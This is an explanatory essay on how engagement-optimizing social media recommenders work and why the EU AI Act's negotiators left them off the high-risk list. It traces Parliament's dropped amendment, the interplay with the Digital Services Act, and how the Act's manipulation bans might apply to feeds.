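# Why AI regulators judged engagement-optimizing recommender systems to be low risk

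## How recommenders pursue engagement, and how AI laws sort risk

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, posts or products, for each user. On social media, these systems mainly optimize for engagement, which is measured user activity such as clicks, watch time, likes and return visits. Two European Union laws are relevant to them. The AI Act sets duties for AI systems according to how dangerous lawmakers presume their uses to be, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms.

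The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has assessed recommenders under both the AI Act and the DSA, and its conclusions seem hard to reconcile. In December 2023, its *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* listed them with spam filters as AI that poses minimal or no risk. A little over two years later, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the DSA. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) included the app's "highly personalised recommender system" among the offending features.

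The two statements do not necessarily contradict each other. The Commission may still drop the TikTok finding, and a kind of software can be harmless in most of its uses while one company's version causes harm. Whether the statements conflict depends on what a recommender does and what triggers duties under each law.

### From billions of posts to one feed

Large platforms carry too much material for a model to score it all between a user opening the app and the feed appearing, so the system first narrows the selection. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training recommenders, describes the usual industrial design as a search that picks a small set of candidates from billions, followed by a more sophisticated model that ranks them. The For You feed on the social network X is the easiest working example to follow because X publishes code for it. According to X (2026), candidates come from accounts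 the user follows and from a wider pool that a model searches by similarity. The model represents the user's history and each post as lists of numbers, then fetches the posts whose lists best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts and anything from a blocked account. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the code X released in August 2026, scoring reduces a few thousand candidates to 50, and 35 of those appear on the screen.

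For each candidate, the ranking model then estimates the probability that the user will take each of a list of actions. X's documentation from May 2026 lists fifteen, from liking and replying to muting the author and reporting the post. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that most such models, in essence, base their estimates on how similar users have responded to similar posts. Most of the evidence is past behavior because there is so much of it. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos. The predictions are still poor for any single item. He estimates that users engage with under 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. Recommenders are much better at finding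 what groups of users, whether large or niche, will respond to.

The model's output is now a row of probabilities for each post, and the system needs one number to sort by. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the action)

The model learns the probabilities from data, but the company chooses the weights. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) gives X's 2023 weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like, and notes that X lowered the reply weight to 5.0 in the version it published in August 2026. The like weight stayed at 0.5.

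Changing the weights can reverse the order of two posts. In a hypothetical example, a user has a 20% chance of liking post P and a 1% chance of replying to it, and a 4% chance of liking post Q and a 2% chance of replying to it. Under the 2023 weights, P scores 0.10 + 0.135 = 0.235 and Q scores 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.29, so Q ranks first. Under the August 2026 weights, P scores 0.15 and Q scores 0.12, so P ranks first even though nothing about the user has changed.

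X also gives negative weights to predicted blocks, mutes and reports, so its score is not a plain count of activity. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's commentary on each code release, Mick reports that the weight on a predicted "not interested" tap went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December 2026. Mick also found one ranking switch missing from the public code, so outsiders can read most of the design but can't confirm every setting in use.

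Other platforms differ more in which signals they use than in how they combine them. *ReAlign* (2026) predicts clicks, watch time, likes and shares separately, then adds the predictions up with weights. According to Narayanan, YouTube ranks by expected watch time. Less is public about TikTok, but it appears to combine likes, comments and play time, and to give strong weight to whether people watch to the end.

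The system ranks posts mostly by score, with a few corrections. In X's August code, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a post from an account the user does not follow keeps 75%. The system then inserts advertisements, as *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes.

The user then scrolls, and whatever they do or don't do becomes training data for the next round. The platform collects reactions only to what it chose to show. If a user never sees gardening videos, it can't learn whether they like them, which is one reason platforms use some slots for unfamiliar material. Companies also decide how long to wait for the response. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest looked beyond the next click by adding rewards for deeper sessions and for users taking up new interests. Live tests showed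 gains in engagement and in retention, which is also a form of engagement because it measures return visits.

### When the score leaves something out

An objective is misspecified when it omits or distorts part of what people want from the system. Better prediction does not fix this, because the error is in the objective.

In a hypothetical example, viewers watch video A for 6 minutes on average, and 40% of them later call it worthwhile. They watch video B for 4 minutes on average, and 80% call it worthwhile. A system that accurately predicts watch time and ranks by it puts A first. A system that ranks by worthwhile minutes, multiplying average watch time by the share of viewers who call the video worthwhile, gives A a score of 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 and B a score of 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, so it puts B first.

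Worthwhile minutes are a better target here, but an imperfect one. The multiplication is only accurate if satisfied and dissatisfied viewers watched for equally long. Suppose the satisfied 40% watched A for 9 minutes and the rest stopped after 4. The average is still 6, but A now delivers 3.6 worthwhile minutes per viewer and beats B. The answers also depend on who replies to the survey and whether they are asked that evening or a month later. In *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt (2022) argues more generally that a recommender always works with proxies, measurable stand-ins for what matters, and that designers can choose better proxies but never one identical to what matters.

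Narayanan's explanation for why platforms optimize for engagement is mostly technical. A company may want contented users who come back for years, but nobody has a good way to connect that goal to the choice of one post at one moment, whereas engagement provides feedback on every item. Another Knight First Amendment Institute essay puts more weight on money: platforms tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because those measure the attention they sell to advertisers. Both explanations are plausible, but they point to different remedies. Better surveys would help if the obstacle is measurement, but if it is revenue, a company could know that viewers prefer a different post and still show them the more engaging one.

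Whether an objective is misspecified depends partly on whose wants it is supposed to reflect. Maximizing watch time may work well for a firm that sells advertising but badly for its viewers.

Platforms have run into the problems of optimizing for engagement themselves. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them, and uploaders responded with sexualized and misleading thumbnails. The company switched to watch time, which fixed that problem but still optimized for engagement. Facebook's 2018 formula, "meaningful social interactions", was meant to favor posts from friends and family over those from brands. Narayanan concludes that it did the opposite of what Facebook intended, because content that provoked outrage gained reach.

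Ranking posts by what people say they want, rather than by what their clicks suggest, also has drawbacks. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking picked for them. Ranking by stated preference reduced angry and partisan content in that study but may have reinforced echo chambers.

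### Exposure, behavior, mood and preference

People arguing about recommenders often confuse four effects. Suppose a man who watches woodworking videos finds his feed filling up with street arguments. His exposure has changed, because the platform is showing him different things. If he now stays for fifty minutes a night instead of thirty, his behavior has changed too. If he goes to bed angrier, or thinks worse of the city council, his mood or opinion has changed. All of this can happen without preference shaping, which is a lasting change in what a person wants, caused by what a system shows them. For his preferences to have been shaped, he would have to go on wanting street arguments after the feed stopped supplying them.

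Each kind of effect requires different evidence. Researchers can record what a recommender shows by using automated accounts, without any human users. Platform logs record what users do. To measure effects on mood and opinion, researchers need surveys, ideally of people they have randomly assigned to different feeds. To measure lasting changes in preferences, they need to run a similar experiment, wait, then offer everyone the same choices and check whether the groups still choose differently.

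Inferring one effect from another often leads to mistakes. The man may click on more arguments only because the feed offers more of them, without any change in his tastes. Conversely, an experiment that finds no change in political opinions provides little evidence about whether an app is reducing his sleep. The Commission's complaint about TikTok is mainly about a behavior, compulsive use.

Hildebrandt makes the boldest claim of the four, that recommenders tailor their suggestions to change users' preferences into whatever is profitable for the platform. She argues from incentives and the nature of proxies, which gives a reason to expect preference shaping, but whether it happens and how large the effect is remain empirical questions.

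### A shop's suggestions and a social feed

Recommenders became widely known through online shops. Amazon deployed the first large one in the late 1990s, suggesting items that buyers of the same product had also bought. Recommenders became central to social platforms only in the 2010s. Shopping and social media recommenders are still closely related. *The Layout Is the Model* (2025) treats scoring as a single task, whether the system predicts watch time, a like or the value of a purchase.

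Recommenders on shopping sites and social feeds differ in their setting. A shopper usually arrives with something particular to do, and the suggestions are secondary. The shop most wants a purchase, which requires the customer to spend money and think for at least a moment. On social media, scrolling the feed is the activity itself. The feed has no natural end, each item takes only a few seconds, and the platform earns money from the time users spend. Feeds also carry news and opinion from people who adjust what they post to match what spreads. Narayanan gives the example of US politicians who learned to be less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention.

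Shopping recommenders can also optimize for clicks. *MARS Technical Report* (2026), which covers ranking for online shopping, lists one early stage's default weights as 1.5 for predicted clicks, 0.75 for predicted purchases and zero for price. But a badly chosen target in a shop will mostly irritate customers or lead them to buy something they don't want, while in a feed it can influence how people spend hours of their day. The comparison with spam filters seems fairly natural if "recommender systems" means the ones shops use, but odd if it means TikTok's.

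### Two ways of attaching duties

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems into four risk tiers, which set their legal obligations according to their presumed danger. The top tier consists of banned uses, including social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation. High-risk systems, such as software that filters job applications or judges creditworthiness, may be sold but carry the heaviest duties, including risk management, documentation, human oversight and an assessment before they reach the market. The next tier covers chatbots and AI-generated content, for which companies' main duty is disclosure. Everything else is minimal risk and gets no added duties, though existing law still applies; the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* gives video games and spam filters as examples. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions about the Act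 that classification depends on a system's intended purpose. The number of people a system reaches does not by itself raise its tier. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or such a product itself, or if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. The Commission reviews that list every year.

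The DSA's heaviest duties fall on very large online platforms, which the European Commission designates once they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Such a platform must assess the systemic risks of its service, meaning society-wide harms, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them. (In the AI Act, "systemic risk" refers instead to the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models.) The company examines its own recommender's design for risks, rather than checking it against a list of intended purposes. The Commission can fault both the assessment and the remedies, as it provisionally did with TikTok. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) argues that legislators designed the DSA for this kind of risk. If so, the largest feeds remain supervised under the DSA even when the AI Act labels them minimal-risk, but a smaller app running identical ranking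 code would not have to assess systemic risks.

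## How the EU placed recommenders in the lowest tier

Social media recommenders fall into the AI Act's lowest tier by default, because they are not on its high-risk list. No article assigns recommender systems to that tier. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the largest platforms' recommenders to the high-risk list, but by January 2024 the entry was no longer in the text. The negotiating papers make it possible to reconstruct fairly closely what happened in between, but not why it happened.

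### The Commission's list, 2020 to 2022

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI, which *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly note on the Act, describes as a blueprint for the later law. The White Paper proposed binding rules only for high-risk applications. To count as high-risk, an application normally had to operate in a sector where significant risks are to be expected, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and be used in a way likely to create significant risks. The Commission gave the example of a hospital's appointment-scheduling software, which meets the first condition but usually not the second, because a scheduling fault doesn't usually endanger anyone. A few uses, including recruitment and remote biometric identification (recognizing people at a distance, for instance by their faces),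 would count as high-risk in any sector.

A social media feed would probably have failed the two-part test on sector alone, since the Commission's examples did not include media, advertising or online platforms. This would not have meant that feeds were judged safe, because the test does not require anyone to examine a use once its sector is excluded. The Commission was also working on separate rules for platforms, and it proposed the DSA ten months later.

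The AI Act proposal of April 2021 replaced the general test with a list, Annex III, but kept the pairing of sector and use. Each of the list's eight headings named an area, and the entries under it named uses. The eighth heading, "Administration of justice and democratic processes", had a single entry, on AI that helps judges research and apply the law, and no entry on democratic processes.

The impact assessment that accompanied the proposal compared options ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system. The Commission chose one in the middle, with binding rules for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the others. Recommenders, which the broadest option would have covered automatically, would therefore face the heavy duties only if they were included in the list of high-risk systems.

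The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position unanimously on 6 December 2022. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note of 25 September 2023, sets that position beside the other institutions' texts. The member states deleted from the Commission's list police software that searches large data sets for hidden patterns and software that checks whether travel documents are genuine. They added AI that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance, but not recommenders. The DSA had entered into force three weeks before the Council adopted its position.

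### Parliament's amendment

On 11 May 2023, Parliament's Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees held the first formal vote to make recommenders high-risk. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* gives the result as 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The committees added two items to the high-risk list: AI for influencing voters, and the recommenders of very large social media platforms. Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* called the recommender entry a "recent addition", so Parliament seems to have added it fairly late in its drafting. The full Parliament adopted the position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. That vote covered the whole text, so its margin is weak evidence of enthusiasm for any single item.

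The amendment went under the eighth heading, which also covered courts and elections. It applied to AI systems intended for use by social media platforms to recommend user-generated content, if the Commission had designated those platforms as very large under the DSA.

Parliament's entry covered only recommenders that suggest user-generated content on very large social media platforms. It left out online shops such as Amazon, services that offer only licensed films or music, and every smaller app. In April 2023 the Commission had designated its first 17 very large online platforms, and only about eight of them, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Twitter, were social media in the ordinary sense. So even Parliament would have left nearly all recommenders without added duties. The disagreement was about a handful of feeds, though a large share of Europeans use them.

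Parliament gave its reasons in recital 40b, reprinted in Bird & Bird's *Reading Version of the Current Draft of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain a law but impose no duties. Parliament reasoned that these platforms have so many users that they can strongly influence online safety, public opinion and debate, elections and other democratic processes.

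This is an argument about reach and public debate. Parliament did not argue in the recital that feeds pursue the wrong objective, are habit-forming or change what people want. The fate of the amendment therefore does not show what negotiators thought about misspecified objectives, because the text they had did not include that argument.

The recital also addressed the objection that the DSA already covered the same platforms. Parliament wanted the two laws to complement each other. Meeting the AI Act's technical requirements would help a platform assess and reduce its risks under the DSA, and the authorities that enforce the DSA would also enforce this part of the AI Act.

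The amendment would mostly have required procedures and paperwork, but some of the paperwork concerns the system's objective directly. Under the final compromise text, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the provider of a high-risk system must keep a technical file that records "what the system is designed to optimise for", how much the different parameters matter and what trade-offs the designers made. Schönherr's *AI-Act Draft Status 21 January 2024* (2024), a law firm's copy of the agreed text, also includes a requirement that originated in Parliament for the provider to describe how appropriate its performance metrics are for the system.

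For a feed, this would presumably have meant documenting and defending the weights on likes, replies and watch time. An authority could have asked X why it weighted a predicted reply 27 times as heavily as a like. But a company could have documented a bad objective thoroughly and still kept it. It would have had to give the file to authorities on request, with no general duty to publish it.

Providers of high-risk systems also have to run a risk-management process for as long as the system operates. They must identify reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in foreseeable misuse. Because health is included, a platform would have had to consider lost sleep or compulsive use, even though Parliament had defended the amendment mainly by pointing to public debate.

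### A red row in the negotiating table

Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. Before each round, the Council's Presidency, which Spain held in the second half of 2023, sent member states' ambassadors a note asking how far it could compromise. The attached tables had one row for each provision. The first three columns held the Commission's, Parliament's and the Council's versions, and the fourth held the draft agreement. Green marked rows the negotiators had provisionally agreed on, yellow marked rows on which Parliament still had final checks to make, and red marked rows the negotiators would settle after resolving a larger political question.

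In the note of 25 September, the row on recommenders (837b) is red, and its fourth column, for the draft agreement, is empty. The row above, on elections, is green, and its draft agreement repeats Parliament's wording in full. The table below traces the three entries that Parliament wanted under the eighth heading.

| Row | Use of AI | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Draft agreement, 25 September 2023 | Final compromise text, January 2024 |
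|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 837 | Helping courts apply the law | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed (yellow) | Listed |
| 837a | Influencing elections or voting | – | – | Listed | Listed (green) | Listed |
| 837b | Recommending posts on very large social media platforms | – | – | Listed | No text (red) | – |

Both of Parliament's additions were new to the Council, so novelty can't explain why one turned green and the other red. The Presidency said the red rows in Annex III depended on other topics, and it named two, prohibitions and law enforcement. That explanation fits the neighboring red rows reasonably well, since they covered predicting who will commit crimes, lie detectors at borders, and migration forecasts, but it doesn't fit a social media feed well. The closest connection is the Act's ban on manipulative AI, one of the prohibitions, but the Presidency did not make that connection.

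The amendment may have been harder to accept because it included a test of company size. Most entries in Annex III describe a task, such as filtering job applications or scoring credit. The elections entry does too, since it covers AI "intended to be used for influencing" a vote. The recommender entry describes a task performed by a particular class of company, which another law defines by its number of users. Parliament was asking for this new test while the Presidency was moving the list away from tests of company size. In the same September note, the Presidency proposed removing exemptions for small firms that use AI to score credit or price insurance, arguing that in those two cases the effect on people's rights would not depend on the size of the company. Recommending posts is arguably different, since a feed's influence on public debate grows with its audience.

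Parliament and the Council also disagreed about which harms the Act should address. Parliament wanted it to protect democracy, the rule of law and the environment as well as health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the Council's note of January 2024, the compromise mentions the additional interests only in a general statement of the Act's purposes. Later references to risk are confined to health, safety and fundamental rights, as the Council had wanted. This weakened the case for the recommender entry, which Parliament had defended by pointing to public opinion and elections, although the elections entry survived the same change.

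The third trilogue, on 2 and 3 October, ended without agreement on the high-risk list. The Presidency put the list back on the agenda for 24 October, except for the entries on biometrics and law enforcement. Recommenders fell under neither entry, so they were formally up for discussion that day. The Presidency's negotiating mandate was still the September table, in which the row on recommenders had no agreed text.

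In the same note, dated 17 October, the Presidency of the Council of the European Union reviewed "controversial high-risk use cases" in biometrics, police work and migration, and usually gave a reason for what it proposed. It suggested that negotiators could drop pattern-searching software for the police from the high-risk list because it affected rights less than predictive policing did, and migration forecasts because their effect on rights appeared to be negligible. The note did not mention recommenders. The day before the meeting, DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, wrote in its *Open Letter AI Act Trilogues* (2023) that the DSA already "adequately regulates" the recommenders of very large platforms.

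On 24 October the negotiators agreed on how to classify systems as high-risk. By 24 November recommenders were no longer among the open political questions. The Council of the European Union's note of that date names twelve topics for the last round, including prohibitions, police exceptions, general-purpose AI and fines, but not recommenders or the high-risk list as a whole. Among the disputed provisions that the Presidency attached to the note, the only row from Annex III concerned biometrics.

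The same note gives some idea of Parliament's priorities by then. Parliament wanted organizations to assess how high-risk AI would affect fundamental rights before using it. The Council's own position included no such duty, but the Presidency told ambassadors that including some version of it was "absolutely necessary" for a deal. The Presidency gave no such warning about recommenders. If Parliament had been refusing to compromise on them, the Presidency would have had good reason to tell the ambassadors, because it needed their flexibility.

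Four days later the Council of the European Union explained that a companion document, 15695/23, had asked ambassadors to confirm the lines already agreed in the Act's annexes. Most likely, the negotiators dropped row 837b between late September and late November, and Parliament gave it up in the final round without resisting. This is an inference from agendas, because the notes don't identify a meeting at which anyone decided to delete the row.

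The last trilogue ran from 6 to 8 December and took more than 37 hours, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. The public first saw the detailed result through a leak. IAPP's *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online* reports that a journalist published the 892-page table in January 2024 and an adviser in Parliament shared a shorter version the same day. Schönherr's copy includes the elections entry but lacks row 837b. Row 837c contains only the word "deleted". It may be the recommender amendment, renumbered, but its heading ties it to the elections entry, so it doesn't establish when the recommender amendment was deleted.

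The Council's note of 26 January 2024 contains the final compromise text, in which the eighth heading of Annex III has two entries, on courts and on elections. The Presidency summarized the main elements of the deal under fourteen headings without mentioning recommenders. It explained, for instance, that several biometric uses Parliament had wanted to ban would be high-risk instead.

None of these explanations includes a recorded reason for the deletion. The closest is Recital 118 of the Act, which states that AI systems embedded in very large platforms already fall under the DSA's risk-management rules, so the corresponding AI Act duties should be presumed fulfilled unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. This is close to DOT Europe's argument. It concerns which law should apply and assumes that the systems carry risks worth managing. But the recital appears among provisions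 on general-purpose AI models and does not refer to Parliament's amendment, so it shows only that lawmakers were aware of the overlap with the DSA.

The remaining steps did not change how the list treated recommenders. Ambassadors approved the deal on 2 February 2024, and Parliament adopted the text on 13 March. Parliament and the Council signed the Act on 13 June, and it entered into force on 1 August.

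### How recommenders became the Commission's example

The phrase "minimal risk" comes from the Commission's public explanations. The January text's provision on voluntary codes of conduct refers instead to "AI systems other than high-risk AI systems", which means only that a system is not on the high-risk list.

In the press release announcing its proposal on 21 April 2021, the European Commission gave AI-enabled video games and spam filters as examples of minimal-risk AI. In its release of 9 December 2023, the day after the political deal, it replaced video games with recommenders. The surrounding wording hardly changed. In both releases, the Commission said that the vast majority of AI systems fall into this category and pose minimal or no risk to citizens' rights or safety.

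The Commission added recommenders to the phrase at some point in the two and a half years between the two releases, but published no explanation of the change. Either of two explanations fits the dates. The Commission may have been signaling the outcome of the argument over row 837b, or a press officer may have wanted a more familiar example than AI in video games.

When the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, the Commission again gave recommenders and spam filters as examples. But its standing web page about the Act, like the Council's, still listed video games and spam filters. If officials had reached a considered conclusion about recommenders, they would probably have updated the page that most people consult. The inconsistency suggests that the examples were illustrations that nobody checked closely against each other.

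The December release also describes a broader exemption for recommenders than the law gives them. The Commission wrote that they would get a "free-pass and absence of obligations". But the Act's bans apply to any AI system, and a few lines later the Commission listed systems that manipulate behavior "to circumvent users' free will" among those the Act would prohibit. A recommender can also be high-risk if its intended use is on the Act's high-risk list. The entry on recruitment covers AI used "to place targeted job advertisements". Software that decides which users see a vacancy is a recommender in the technical sense, and the January text makes it high-risk when its provider intends it for that purpose.

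Although "absence of obligations" broadly describes how the AI Act treats an ordinary social feed, it is misleading about EU law as a whole, because the DSA had required the first very large platforms to assess and reduce risk since late August 2023. The Commission did not mention the DSA in its press release.

The Commission's remaining claim, that these systems "present only minimal or no risk", is a factual one, and the Act supports it least. A use can be missing from Annex III because it is harmless, because another law covers it, or because one institution wanted it there and another didn't. The record shows that another law covers the largest social feeds and that the institutions disagreed about listing them, but it contains no finding that these feeds are harmless. The Commission treated absence from the list as a finding of safety and left out the qualifications about size and type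 of service that Parliament had written into its amendment.

The Commission claimed a scientific basis for the Act in general. In the background notes to the release, it credited its Joint Research Centre with work that informed the risk classification, but it cited no study of recommenders there. The release also linked to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which the Commission had opened eight months earlier to help it examine the algorithms of very large platforms, including recommenders, under the DSA.

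## How the AI Act's tests apply to a recommender

A company finds its recommender's tier under the AI Act by checking the system against definitions and lists, without having to work out how dangerous it is. Two feeds that run the same ranking code can end up in different tiers. A hypothetical short-video app has 200 million users. Its model predicts how long each user will watch each clip and how likely they are to return the next day, and the app ranks clips by a weighted sum of the two.

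### The short-video feed

The Act applies only to AI systems. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission repeats the Act's definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The video feed easily meets this definition, but a chronological feed probably doesn't, because a person wrote the sorting rule in advance and the software infers nothing.

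The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to *Risk levels*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. To classify its feed, a company only has to check whether the system matches an entry on the Act's high-risk list. It doesn't have to estimate probability or severity, because Parliament and the Council were supposed to have done that when they wrote the list.

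Whether a system matches an entry in Annex III depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documentation, advertising and public statements. This provider describes its feed as a way to find entertaining videos. Entertainment is not among the eight areas in Annex III, which are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Many users may get their news from the app, and some may vote differently as a result, but the elections entry covers only systems intended to influence votes. If the company told political campaigns that its feed could swing undecided voters, that claim would be evidence of a different purpose.

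The feed is therefore minimal-risk. The Bundesnetzagentur's guide is less clear. It groups personalized product suggestions with spam filters as posing no particular risk, but later puts "recommendation algorithms" in the tier above, which carries transparency duties. The second classification looks like a mistake, since the Act's transparency duties cover things like chatbots, emotion recognition and AI-generated content. Platforms do have to disclose the main parameters of their recommenders, but that duty comes from the DSA.

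### The same code, recommending jobs

Suppose the company adds a jobs tab that runs on the same code. The model now predicts which vacancies a user will open, and employers pay to reach likely candidates. The tab fits the recruitment entry in the high-risk list because it targets job advertisements. Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) reproduces the list.

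The provider of a listed system can sometimes avoid the high-risk tier by showing that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people can't use this exemption, and a personalized job feed profiles everyone who uses it. A feed that serves job seekers without targeting anything for employers is harder to classify, because its provider could argue that it helps people search and doesn't recruit them. The European Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems might settle this, but they were still in preparation in May 2026, according to the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the Act's lists.

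There is a reasonable case for treating the job feed and the video feed differently, because harm from the job feed is easier to identify and test. If it shows a vacancy to 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 equally qualified women, a regulator can measure the gap, and discrimination law already provides grounds for objecting to it. Regulators have no comparable benchmark for how many videos someone should watch before bed.

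But the difference does not depend on the objective. Both feeds could rank by predicted clicks and serve their users badly as a result, yet only the job feed's provider would have to document what the feed optimizes for and why.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A private company's system already on the market by then is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. Platforms frequently adjust their ranking weights, and it is unclear whether new weights would count as a significant design change.

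The employment heading also covers access to self-employment. MLex's *EU's AI Act self-employment provisions raise social media scope-creep questions* raised the possibility that this provision could bring platform recommenders back into the Act's scope after negotiators had rejected Parliament's amendment. Many video creators depend on the feed for their income. The argument seems weak for a feed meant to choose clips for viewers, but it would be stronger if a platform used the same scores to decide which creators to pay or drop.

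### What a focus on individual harm can miss

Suppose the video feed gives one user in 10,000 a serious sleep disorder each year. Most people would accept a risk that small without much thought. The table compares the feed with hiring software that wrongly rejects one applicant in 100. All the numbers are invented.

| System | People affected by its decisions | Yearly risk per person | Expected cases per year |
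|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software | 50,000 | 1 in 100 | 500 |
| Short-video feed | 200 million | 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 |

The feed is 100 times less likely to harm any one person, but it causes 40 times as many cases because it reaches far more people. The Act's definition of risk does not specify whether to use the probability of harm to one person or across everyone a system reaches, and a list of uses makes it easy to think only about the first. The estimate, quoted by the European Commission, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements also ignores reach, since it counts a feed with 200 million users the same as a spam filter with 10,000.

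Scale does matter when the Commission decides whether to add a use to Annex III. Under Article 7, it must consider how widely people are likely to use a system and how much harm the system has caused or could cause. Other criteria include the harm's potential to affect many people, the likely benefits, and how well existing EU law prevents or remedies the harm. The full list appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

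Under those last criteria, the example's 20,000 cases can't determine a tier on their own. The feed may also do good. If it relieves enough loneliness to prevent depression in one user in 8,000, it prevents 25,000 cases a year. That doesn't cancel the harm to the people who can't sleep, but a regulator would have to consider both. Existing law matters too. If measures under the DSA already prevent half the sleep disorders, the case for a higher tier depends on whether risk management and paperwork would prevent any of the other 10,000.

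Causation is harder to prove. Suppose one person in 1,000 would develop the disorder each year without the app. That makes 200,000 cases among its 200 million users, and suppose the feed raises the total to 220,000. For any one patient, the chance that the feed was responsible is 20,000 in 220,000, or about 9%. No doctor could tell which 20,000 cases the feed caused. An experiment would need roughly 1.6 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. A large platform can run a trial of that size, but outside researchers almost never can.

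The reply therefore shows that classification requires more than multiplication, but not that a feed belongs in the lowest tier. Somebody would still have to estimate the feed's benefits, its causal effect and the harm the DSA prevents.

### The ban on manipulative techniques

A minimal-risk feed is still subject to Article 5, which lists the banned practices. The original bans have applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of annual turnover.

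The European Commission has published guidelines on how it interprets the bans, but they are not binding (Radel-Cormann, *Prohibited AI practices*, 2025). It approved a draft on 4 February 2025, but the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption (European Commission, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2025). The final version is dated 29 July (European Commission, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, 2025).

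Two of the bans are relevant to feeds. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. According to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, both apply only if the system has the objective or effect of materially distorting behavior in a way that makes significant harm reasonably likely.

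To apply the manipulation ban to the video feed, an authority would first have to identify a prohibited technique. The feed is not subliminal in the ordinary sense, because users can see every clip. Deception would require something false, such as a fake alert that a friend has posted. The remaining possibility is manipulation, and Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the guidelines distinguish it from lawful persuasion. Recital 29 of the Act, as reproduced in AGORA's unofficial copy, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), extends the idea to techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. That could describe a feed that users know is keeping them awake. But the same recital protects common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law, and showing people clips they are likely to watch is among the most common practices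 online.

The word "purposefully" creates another difficulty, because the company can argue that it set out to predict watch time and had no plan to manipulate anyone. Internal messages showing that staff knew about compulsive use and kept the design anyway would weaken that defense considerably.

Distortion is probably easier to establish, because the authority has to prove only an effect, not that the company intended it. Suppose a randomized test finds that people scroll for 50 minutes a night on the personalized feed and 30 on a chronological one. That is a sizable change in behavior, although the company would reply that people spend longer on things they enjoy.

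The feed must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so cause them to make one they would not otherwise have made. This wording fits a decision such as buying insurance or voting better than it fits scrolling until one in the morning. Someone who does that makes several hundred small, unimportant decisions to watch another clip, and can see the time while making them.

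The last test is harm. According to EPR, the guidelines count significant physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and recital 29 includes harm that accumulates over time, so months of lost sleep could qualify. The authority would still have to link the lost sleep to the feed, which would be hard to do for any particular person if the only evidence were a 10% rise in a common disorder.

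The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities fits some feeds better. It covers vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it doesn't require an impaired decision. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists addictive dopamine loops and reinforcement schedules among the guidelines' examples, along with toys that encourage children to take risks. The guidelines exclude games and learning apps that generally bring benefits. A feed that rewards 12-year-olds unpredictably to keep them scrolling looks a lot like the banned example. The ban doesn't cover a healthy, financially secure adult who can't put the same app down.

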